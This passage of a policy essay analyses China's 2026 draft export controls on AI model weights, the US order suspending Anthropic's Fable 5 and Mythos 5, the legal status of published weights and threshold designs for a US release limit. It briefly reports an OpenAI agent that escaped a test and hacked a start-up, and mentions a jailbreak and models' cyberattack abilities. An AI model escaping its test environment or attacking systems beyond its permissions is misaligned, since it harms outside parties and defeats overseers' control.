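| The developer sells hosted access to anyone abroad with few checks | 30% | 90% | 14% |

The first observation is unlikely even if the model is dangerous, but it is ten times less likely if the model is harmless, so it is strong evidence of danger. In the last row, the probability of danger falls below the original 20%. Someone who knew only that the model was closed would become more worried, but if they also knew that anyone could rent it, they should become less worried than they were at the start.

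The calculation also assumes that whoever withholds the model has some idea whether it is dangerous. If nobody in China tested it properly, withholding it cannot be strong evidence about its risks.

### The talks of summer 2026

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month talking with leading companies about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The report, carried by The Standard as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, along with officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The limits under discussion would have applied to closed models as well as open ones, and perhaps only to future models.

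One source said that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Both ideas fit a wish to protect an asset much better than a fear of dangerous models. An openly released model cannot be stolen, and a start-up's investors have little to do with whether its model can write malware.

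The talks also followed a dispute over ownership. In April, the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore. According to Reuters' sources, the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. New rules in June tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

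Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported details that supported the same conclusion. The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), a Reuters summary of that report, says that regulators were asking companies how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and leading start-ups. They had discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights and transfers of important training data abroad. They had also asked about preventing foreign chipmakers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Chip designs are valuable, but publishing them does not help criminals attack hospitals. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, although the October draft included both chip designs and model weights.

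The strongest hint of danger in the Reuters report concerns an American model, Anthropic's Mythos. Two sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, had responded to the same fear by saying China needed its own Mythos. A government that thinks this way might well keep such a model private once it has one, both because it believes the model is dangerous and because it believes the model is a weapon worth owning.

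The timing gives some support to the idea that Beijing is imitating Washington, which ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models on 12 June, during the month of meetings. *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the possible Chinese restrictions as mirroring Washington's moves and as a sign that both governments now regard the best models as strategic assets. But the American order can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese lawyers were discussing similar controls in May. At a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file a notice, frontier technology would face security assessments and export controls, and core technology that affected national security would, in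 principle, not be open-sourced.

Restricting foreign access would also hurt China. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) notes that it would upend the strategy that made Chinese AI companies global players. That officials were willing to consider it despite the damage suggests they had a strong motive, though it could have been any of several.

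In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster proposed two signs to watch for after the Reuters report: a closed-only release from a laboratory that had previously published its best model, and any indication that open models contained limits the government had required. By the end of November, something close to each had happened. Alibaba had launched a flagship without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had weakened their models' cyber abilities before release. But Alibaba had withheld flagships before, so its decision is a poor test, and no one has reported that the government required the changes at Tencent and Moonshot. A closed flagship from DeepSeek or Moonshot would be more informative, because they have less history of withholding their best models.

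### What Xi and the ministry said

Ten days after the first reports of the talks, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks people who took this as a promise to keep publishing read too much into it. Openness was in the first of Xi's four views on AI, but the second called for more awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed.

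Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. That seems right, so the speech does little to distinguish between the explanations. Xi has been pairing development with security since at least 2014, and he would probably have given much the same speech whether or not officials feared the next Kimi model.

The release of Kimi K3 is better evidence of how officials judge the danger of open weights. Moonshot uploaded the model's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, while the ministry was still consulting companies about possible limits. Officials had the power and the time to stop the release if they had considered K3 too dangerous to publish.

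The ministry published the draft rules in October and gave its reasons for them. ITHome's copy of the ministry's answers lists two considerations for the AI entries: keeping AI safe and controllable, and encouraging open source. On safety, the ministry warned that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. It also said that every major economy had some form of export controls, that China had consulted international practice, and that the rules were not aimed at any country.

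In its warning about malicious code, the ministry named a specific ability, a way to misuse it and who might do so. That is close to a finding of danger, although the ministry published no tests. It said nothing comparable about the weights of large general models.

The ministry also cited national security to defend its new controls on solar technology, saying the technology has growing uses in spacecraft, defence and drones. Yet one of the solar entries covers the engineering of factories that make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year. China dominates that industry and has obvious commercial reasons to protect it. The ministry justifies its polysilicon and malware controls in similar words, so its use of the word "security" is not evidence of which technologies it actually fears.

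It also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. A government would treat an asset this way, since protecting an outdated production method brings little benefit. A list based on danger could also shrink, because restricting a tool achieves less once everyone has something better, but malware that still works would remain dangerous however old it was.

The draft is only weakly securitized by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's standard. The ministry called it routine work, based it on an ordinary trade law and asked the public for comments. None of this is an emergency measure. The July idea of prosecuting leaks under the national security law came much closer to meeting that standard, but the ministry did not mention it in its October answers.

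### What the draft treats as dangerous

The same announcement also covers technologies that really are dangerous, and it seems to treat frontier weights differently from them. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes the biomedical part, which would prohibit specified genetic modification of pathogens without the exceptions that the draft allows for commercial platforms. The rule for reusable platforms for developing gene therapies is softer. A Chinese company could not sell one to a foreign owner, but it could license the platform abroad or use it to serve foreign customers.

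| Technology | Proposed treatment | What the treatment resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Specified pathogen modification | Ban, without the platform exceptions | Control of a danger |
| AI-driven malicious code for attacks on critical systems | Ban | Control of a danger |
| Gene-therapy platforms | Ban on selling ownership; licensing and services allowed | Protection of an asset |
| Weights of the largest or highest-ranked models | Licence, automatic for open-source release; hosted access free | Neither, exactly |

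The same document banned the export of modified pathogens but only required a licence for frontier weights, which suggests that officials thought the weights were less dangerous. They also left hosted access to the same models outside the controls, so a foreign criminal with an account could use a model whose weights needed a licence. ChinaTalk likewise classes the controls on frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities and training data as mainly protecting state security.

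The choice of legal instrument also fits this reading, though more weakly. Akin notes that the catalogue is not part of China's regime for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the same week, the ministry and the equipment department of China's Central Military Commission used that regime to tighten controls on drones. But the technology catalogue also contains the malware and pathogen bans, so officials do not use it only for harmless technology.

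The draft places stricter limits on installing a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers than on releasing the weights to the whole world. That is hard to explain if the aim is to protect an asset, and harder still if the aim is to contain a danger.

Beijing may have made the exception because it believes it gains when Chinese models are widely adopted. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang, argue that countries that adopt an open Chinese model will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with it. On this view, China uses the asset by publishing it but would lose it if the developer were sold to Meta. Registration is triggered by, among other things, the transfer of a technology's ownership or control to a foreign party, which ChinaTalk reads as turning the Manus decision into a general rule.

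The draft also gives officials information and options. It requires registration while the new entries are still a proposal. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. A government that had already decided frontier weights were too dangerous to publish would have less need to collect data first.

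Bargaining explains some of the remaining details. According to ChinaTalk, the catalogue has in recent years mostly listed technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage, such as rare earth processing. The ministry promised extra help with technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding countries. It also published the draft after repeated US threats over the summer. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded to threats of US sanctions over distillation by accusing Washington of politicising and weaponising technology and trade. Days earlier, Uren had described both governments as preparing to restrain open-weight models.

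Model weights are a poorer bargaining chip than rare earths, however. A factory that runs out of magnets has to stop, but a company that doesn't get the next Qwen can keep using the last one. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors gave The Straits Times a simpler reading, pointing out that the draft targets AI, solar power and biotechnology, industries in which China has a growing edge. The asset explanation predicts this pattern.

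### Why Alibaba closed its models

Alibaba's spring closure is the best-documented case of a Chinese company withholding a flagship, and the evidence for a commercial motive is good. ChinaTalk attributed the closure to a shortage of money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese state had praised open source without paying for much of it. Webster also thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation. Alibaba owns a huge cloud business, so it can serve more users itself than a start-up can, and customers who come for Qwen might buy its other services.

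An internal dispute at Alibaba supports this account. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported in January that the company's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. This reported disagreement over revenue came months before the ministry's talks.

Then, in August, Alibaba published a top-tier model newer than the ones it had withheld, and asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue. If Alibaba had withheld models in the spring because they were dangerous, it should have withheld this newer and presumably stronger one too. Revenue sharing gave it a new way to earn money from open weights, which easily explains the reversal.

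Alibaba's November closure is harder to interpret because it came after the draft rules. Ding and Anderson gave no reason for it. Alibaba's history makes a commercial motive the best guess, but the draft rules also gave the company a new reason not to publish, since hosted access would need no licence. If Alibaba publishes the weights soon after the final rules appear, uncertainty about the law probably caused the delay. If it sells hosted access worldwide and never publishes, revenue is the more likely motive. Tight restrictions on hosted use, or the removal of one particular ability before a later release, would make concern about danger a more likely explanation.

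The best Chinese evidence of danger comes from models that companies did publish. Tencent and Moonshot both weakened the cyber abilities of models they could have released unchanged, and companies don't usually make a product worse without a reason. Their own tests may have worried them, or they may have wanted to stay clear of the proposed ban on tools that generate malicious code. Either way, someone in China had singled out cyberattacks as a problem, and the companies addressed it without closing their models.

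### Webster's case against expecting a crackdown

Predictions that Beijing would shut down open release began almost as soon as DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Kimi K3. Webster replies that the surprise may reveal more about observers' theories of China than about China. He compares it to the long-running question of why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer, which a former professor of his likened to waiting for Godot.

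Webster starts from the fact that Beijing can stop releases and had not stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He infers that officials considered the risks acceptable, given what China gains in reputation, foreign customers and pressure on American companies' prices. He then asks what might change their minds.

He doubts that political dissent would. Chinese users have to verify their identities to reach large audiences online, and the state watches the platforms closely, so dissidents with a good model would still struggle to organise without being traced. A cyber threat is more plausible, but American spies and saboteurs could already get into Chinese systems before these models existed, and most other attackers need skill and computing power as well as a model. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people can run the largest models on a threatening scale, and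 that the United States, the one country that clearly can, already has stronger models.

A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might alarm Chinese leaders more. Even then, Webster says, they could require developers to remove dangerous information from training data or strengthen refusals. Chinese leaders may also expect a warning. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, any new danger should appear in American models first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release.

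Events since August have mostly supported this argument. Webster had asked whether Chinese officials would accept the spread of abilities like those of Mythos. In August, Beijing allowed Z.ai to publish GLM-5.3, which, by Anthropic's account, produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos. The October draft included automatic licences for open-source release, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

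Webster's argument has two weak points. He infers what officials thought from what they allowed, but they may not have known how capable GLM-5.3 was before Z.ai released it. And a fast follower gets a warning only if the leader meets the danger first and others hear about it. A Chinese laboratory that specialised in biology could overtake the Americans in that field, and an American company might keep an incident quiet. Webster accepts that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced releases. He argues against confidently expecting a crackdown, and on the evidence up to early December he was right.

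### What each reading would mean for US policy

If China withheld a model because tests showed it was dangerous, that would directly support a US limit. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whoever publishes it, so an American model with the same ability should stay private. But CAISI can test American models itself, and a direct test is much better evidence than a guess about why Beijing acted. Chinese withholding would be most informative if Chinese testers had found a danger that Americans had not looked for. Even then, the useful evidence would be their results, which American testers could try to reproduce.

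Securitization is riskier to learn from, because each government can take the other's fear as confirmation of its own. Suppose Washington restricts a model, Beijing copies the restriction, and Washington then cites Beijing's decision as proof that the restriction was right. Washington would be counting its own judgement twice. Neither government would have learned anything new about the model, but both would be more convinced that AI was a contest for survival. Such a loop began to form over the summer, when Chinese officials worried about Mythos in American hands and American officials threatened Chinese developers with sanctions.

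That kind of race could make both countries less safe. Laboratories have reason to test less if they expect to lose by pausing, and governments that regard every model as a weapon have reason to hide their test results. A US release limit might still be justified, but basing it on the model's measured abilities would give Beijing less reason to see it as a move against China. Such a limit would also be easier to withdraw if the measurements turned out to be wrong.

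If Beijing withholds its models to protect assets or because it fears acquisition, that shows it considers them valuable. Washington might conclude that American models are valuable too, but their developers already have strong incentives to protect them, and most do. Stopping an American company from giving away its own work would be industrial policy if the aim were to preserve a national lead. It would need an economic justification, and the losses to American researchers and start-ups would count heavily against it.

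A commercial closure is not evidence of danger, but it still reduces what people can download. The four-premise argument depends only on that reduction, so it applies here too, although with less force. Alibaba could change its mind next quarter, as it did in August. A company that closes a model to make money will also want to sell hosted access to as many customers as possible, so attackers can use the hosted model instead unless the company screens customers well. A company that closed a model because it thought the model was dangerous would be more likely to restrict hosted access too and to keep the model closed, so a US limit would keep the ability from attackers for longer.

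If Beijing is withholding models as a bargaining tactic, a trade agreement could end the closure. A permanent American limit adopted in response to the closure might then outlast the situation that justified it.

### Why continued release does not show safety

The same reasoning applies when Chinese developers keep publishing. In the earlier illustration, 4 of the 20 dangerous models and 48 of the 80 others were released with open weights. A published model therefore had a 4 in 52 chance of being dangerous, or about 8%, compared with 20% for all 100 models.

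Even that drop assumes that developers or officials in China would withhold four out of five dangerous models. That is too optimistic if Webster is right that Beijing tolerates a good deal of risk. If they withheld only half, 10 of the 58 published models would be dangerous, about 17%, so release would barely change the original estimate. Closure would also be weaker evidence of danger, raising the probability only to 24%.

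Chinese officials also weigh harm to China against benefits to China, so an attack on a hospital in Ohio might count for little unless people blamed China for it. They might reasonably accept the release of a model that American officials would not, even if both governments were right about what the model can do.

Americans can be misled if they treat the release of a Chinese model's weights as evidence that the model is safe. The Chinese government did not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but Irregular's tests showed that the model's cyber abilities were not harmless.

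## Licences, thresholds and other legal forms of a US limit

If CAISI's tests showed that an American model was too dangerous to publish, it isn't clear what officials could do. At the start of December 2026, no federal rule forbade, delayed or required a licence for publishing the weights of an American model. In June the government had forced a company to switch off two hosted models almost immediately, but it used export rules that generally don't apply to software anyone can download.

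### Five forms, from mild to strict

The mildest form of limit is a test before release. A developer hands over the model for a fixed period, and government or independent testers look for dangerous abilities. For open weights, they would also need to fine-tune the model the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A test is effective only if the developer heeds a bad result or someone else has the power to act on it. Under the voluntary federal framework for closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a review lasts 30 days, during which the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. The delay and security measures are harder for a start-up to manage than for OpenAI.

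Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and to more later. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. A developer of open weights could offer hosted access for some months, watch how people misuse the model, and then publish the weights. Defenders would have time to prepare, though people who must run models on their own machines would have to wait. But published weights can't be recalled, so staging only delays the harm from a model that will still be dangerous when they come out.

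The Manhattan Institute proposes a version of staging that would increase the supply of American weights. AI companies would get the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, and in exchange they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that few models would be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the companies' intellectual property.

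A rule could instead require developers to remove named capabilities, as Tencent and Moonshot reportedly did with cyberattack skills in November. This would leave most users with a good model, but the capabilities are hard to name. According to Anthropic, the technique that alarmed the government in June was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Security teams make the same request every day, so a model that could not do this would be safer to publish but much less useful to them.

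Under a licensing rule with a threshold, developers would need official approval to release any model that was large or capable enough. Officials could refuse dangerous models and attach conditions to others. Ordinary export licences work this way because officials can check a known buyer. Anyone can download weights from Hugging Face, so officials would have to approve publication to the whole world or refuse it. Just Security points out that controlling who receives a model would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would end open access. Licensing also gives officials discretion, and delays would hurt developers even when officials approved the release.

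Prohibition is the strictest form. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in early 2025 would have banned the export of all AI models to China, including open-source ones, as well as imports from China. An American developer could hardly have published weights without breaking such a law, since anyone in China could download them from a public website. The ban would have stopped both the exploit writer and the office assistant from the earlier example, but it would not have prevented theft.

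### The June order to Anthropic

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most advanced models before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government.

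On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

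The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had been shown a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm a report that the head of Amazon had raised the alarm. The government published no test results, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger.

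Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the rest. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models. Some later accounts describe this as a partial reversal, perhaps because the public still couldn't use Mythos, but Anthropic had never offered Mythos to the public. The German broadcaster DW reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. The government therefore got some of what it wanted without publishing a rule.

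BIS uses "is-informed" letters to tell individual companies privately that they now need a licence for a particular transaction. Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also warned that companies which skipped the voluntary framework now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal". Such tools can make a voluntary programme feel compulsory. National Law Review says that OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over some of its customers that same month.

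The June letter had a strong effect but a much weaker legal basis. Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such grounds against every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

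It was also doubtful whether Anthropic had exported anything. A person who sends Fable a question gets back text and never sees the weights or the code. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

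Commerce could answer that access to a model amounts to transfer because users can copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Programmers can also reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

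An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the customer wanted a court to stop. Members of Congress from both parties had already asked about the legal basis in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it, which seems right for closed models.

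### Why published weights are different

If an American developer emailed its weights to one laboratory in Shenzhen, the law would be clearer than it was for Fable. The laboratory would receive the technology itself, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules. But if the developer posted the same weights on a public website, it could rely on section 734.7 of those rules, which excludes published technology and software from control.

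The exclusion covers material made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and the rules give posting on a public website as an example. Lawyers could argue over whether it covers weights that come with a restrictive licence or that users must apply to download. But the rules are loosest for ordinary open releases, which spread weights most widely, and Beijing's draft rules have the same oddity.

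Commerce might try to send its letter before the upload, while the weights are private and the exclusion doesn't yet apply. The developer would reply that the rules leave people free to publish, and that requiring a licence to publish would make the exclusion meaningless. No court appears to have decided this question for model weights. Commerce would also have to learn of the model before the upload. It could still cut off access to Fable when it sent the Anthropic letter three days after release, but three days after an open release, copies would be all over the world.

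The Commerce Department wrote the export-control exclusion for published technology and software and could change it. It already controls some published encryption software, which is a precedent for an exception covering open weights. The Biden administration chose not to make that exception in its January 2025 rule on model weights, which covered only closed models. An exception would face a First Amendment challenge, as encryption controls did in the 1990s.

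### Are weights speech?

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but officials told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for him two to one. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. The licensing system gave officials nearly unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants go to court.

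The full court agreed to rehear *Bernstein* and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the judges could decide the case again. The panel's opinion is therefore influential but not binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is better authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that the government may restrict code because of what it makes computers do, if the restriction serves an important interest and goes no further than that interest requires. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington had upheld export controls on a disk containing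 encryption code, even though the State Department allowed the export of a book containing the same code.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how it works, but nobody learns much by reading a list of two trillion numbers. In this respect weights resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* panel expressly gave no opinion. Defenders of publishing weights can reply that researchers communicate through them, since publication lets others check a paper's claims, study the model's behaviour and criticise it. A court could accept this and still uphold a narrow restriction because of what the model does when someone runs it.

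Papers and readable code have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than weights do. A limit on weights alone therefore has a better chance in court than one that also covers training methods, even though Chinese laboratories may want the methods most.

How a limit is administered matters as much as what it covers. The *Bernstein* panel's complaints would apply almost word for word to a system in which officials wrote private letters under an unpublished standard. A licence with public criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal would be far easier to defend.

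The president could not easily avoid these problems by using emergency economic powers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the statute behind American financial sanctions contains the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from controlling "informational materials". The customer who sued over Fable argues that the model and its answers are informational materials. If a court agreed about a hosted model, published weights would presumably qualify too.

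### What the ENFORCE Act would have added

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the ENFORCE Act, *H.R. 8315* (2024), in the U.S. House on 8 May 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3. Its chairman, Michael McCaul, who wrote the bill, said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The bill never became law.

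The ENFORCE Act would have settled two questions about BIS's authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, which supported the bill, says BIS would clearly have had power over the weights of "covered" systems, which the bill defined by their capabilities. Baker Botts' *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation* adds that BIS could also have controlled what Americans do in relation to such systems. The second power matters more for open release because uploading weights is something an American developer does. BIS might have regulated the upload directly instead of arguing about whether the weights count as an exported item.

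Critics and supporters disagreed about what the bill would do. Just Security wrote that it could effectively prohibit open-weight releases, while the Foundation for American Innovation said that it imposed no new restrictions. Both descriptions are defensible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) says that BIS would have gained authority "without requiring BIS to do so", so BIS could have left the power unused for years or used it to make open release of covered models impossible. To use it, BIS would still have needed to write a rule, decide whether to keep the exclusion for published software and defend the result under the First Amendment, which no ordinary statute can override.

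McCaul's remark also raises doubt about the legal authority for the June order. If BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems in 2024 and Congress passed nothing afterwards, it is hard to see where the authority came from in 2026. The government could answer that Congress sometimes clarifies powers an agency already has, and the bill's supporters did describe it as a clarification.

### The federal position in December 2026

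The executive order of 2 June remained the main federal policy on testing advanced models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to design classified tests of cyber ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

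White House officials presented the resulting framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so the available details come from people briefed on it. Axios' sources said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that this exemption covers American open models as well as Chinese ones. News coverage concentrated on the Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that they would not face testing and called the decision a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of open and closed models alike. The framework distinguishes models by how developers release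 them, not by country, so an American company can avoid the review by irreversibly publishing its weights.

Not all small developers welcomed the exemption meant to leave open models alone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some open-weight companies were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved. If customers did, the exemption could reduce open-weight companies' sales.

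The exemption may not last. At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open weights, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. In October Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, warned that people can use released open models for "nefarious" purposes. *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, from Asianet Newsable, lists a study of AI risks and work on incident reporting among the force's first projects, but no limit on releases. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said in August that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an industry body to oversee safety reviews, modelled on the one that supervises stockbrokers, but it is unclear whether it would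 cover open weights.

Congress may matter more from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the current proposals. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The reported changes would expand safety-incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, but they don't include a licence for publishing weights. The export provisions that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill concern chips. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power could become a limit on release if Congress allowed its use before weights are published.

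A Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked a start-up. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill as a response to calls for a government off switch. Such a switch would not reach copies of a model that people had already downloaded, so the bill shows how much of the debate assumes closed models.

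### Three ways to set a threshold

Any limit stricter than voluntary testing needs a rule for which models it covers. Kimi K3 is a good test case because different thresholds would classify it differently if an American company had built the same model and wanted to publish it.

| Threshold | Kimi K3's result | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | Probably no more than about 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
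| At least 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| Finishes the 32-step simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts | Finished it once | Yes |
| Runs any program it likes through a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Never, with 41 known flaws to work from | No |

The first two results differ because of the model's design. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × (parameters used for each token) × (tokens in the training data)

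Training a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations if the model used every parameter for every token, well above the threshold. If it were a mixture of experts that used only 50 billion parameters for each token, training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold.

A compute threshold is practical because a company knows before it starts training whether the rule will apply. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must disclose their safety practices, which is reasonable because a wrongly included developer only has more paperwork. But a compute threshold is a poor basis for stopping a release. Training methods keep improving, and distillation lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing power of its own, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models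 each year.

Size is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can count the parameters in a file, but it is a poor measure of danger. A size threshold would treat Kimi K3.1 Pro the same as K3, even though Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities. GLM-5.3 would fall below both simple thresholds, despite its strong results at cyberattacks.

Of the three, only tested capability measures what a limit is supposed to prevent. As the table shows, though, the result depends on which test officials choose and where they set the threshold. Developers learn the result only after paying for training. A low score also needs more investigation than a high one, because hostile fine-tuning may bring out abilities the test missed.

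The federal framework relies on capability tests but keeps them classified. Publishing the tests could help companies train for them and show attackers what to look for. But a developer that can't see the threshold can't design a model to stay below it. Mayer Brown suggests a better approach for export controls, in which BIS would use a category reserved for newly controlled items to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. BIS could state the type of capability and the score without releasing the test questions.

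Regulators could combine the methods by using compute or size to decide which models need testing and capability to decide which ones developers may publish. A large office assistant would then need testing, but its developer could still publish it. GLM-5.3 would still avoid testing unless the compute or size threshold was low or the rule also covered models trained for coding and security work. A low threshold would send many harmless models to testing, so CAISI would need enough staff to clear them quickly.

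### What "more defensible" requires

A closed Chinese frontier would make a US limit more likely to work, because attackers would wait longer for comparable weights. Its defenders would still have to show that the restricted model is dangerous, that the limit is proportionate and that the government has the authority to impose it.

Evidence of danger has to come from tests of the particular model. In June the Commerce Department had practical power over Fable but published no evidence, and it could not persuade even a company that supports government power to block unsafe models. If GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things, had not existed, the order would have faced one fewer objection, but the jailbreak at issue would still have been weak. Similarly, the disappearance of Kimi and Qwen would remove an objection to a US limit without showing that any particular model is dangerous.

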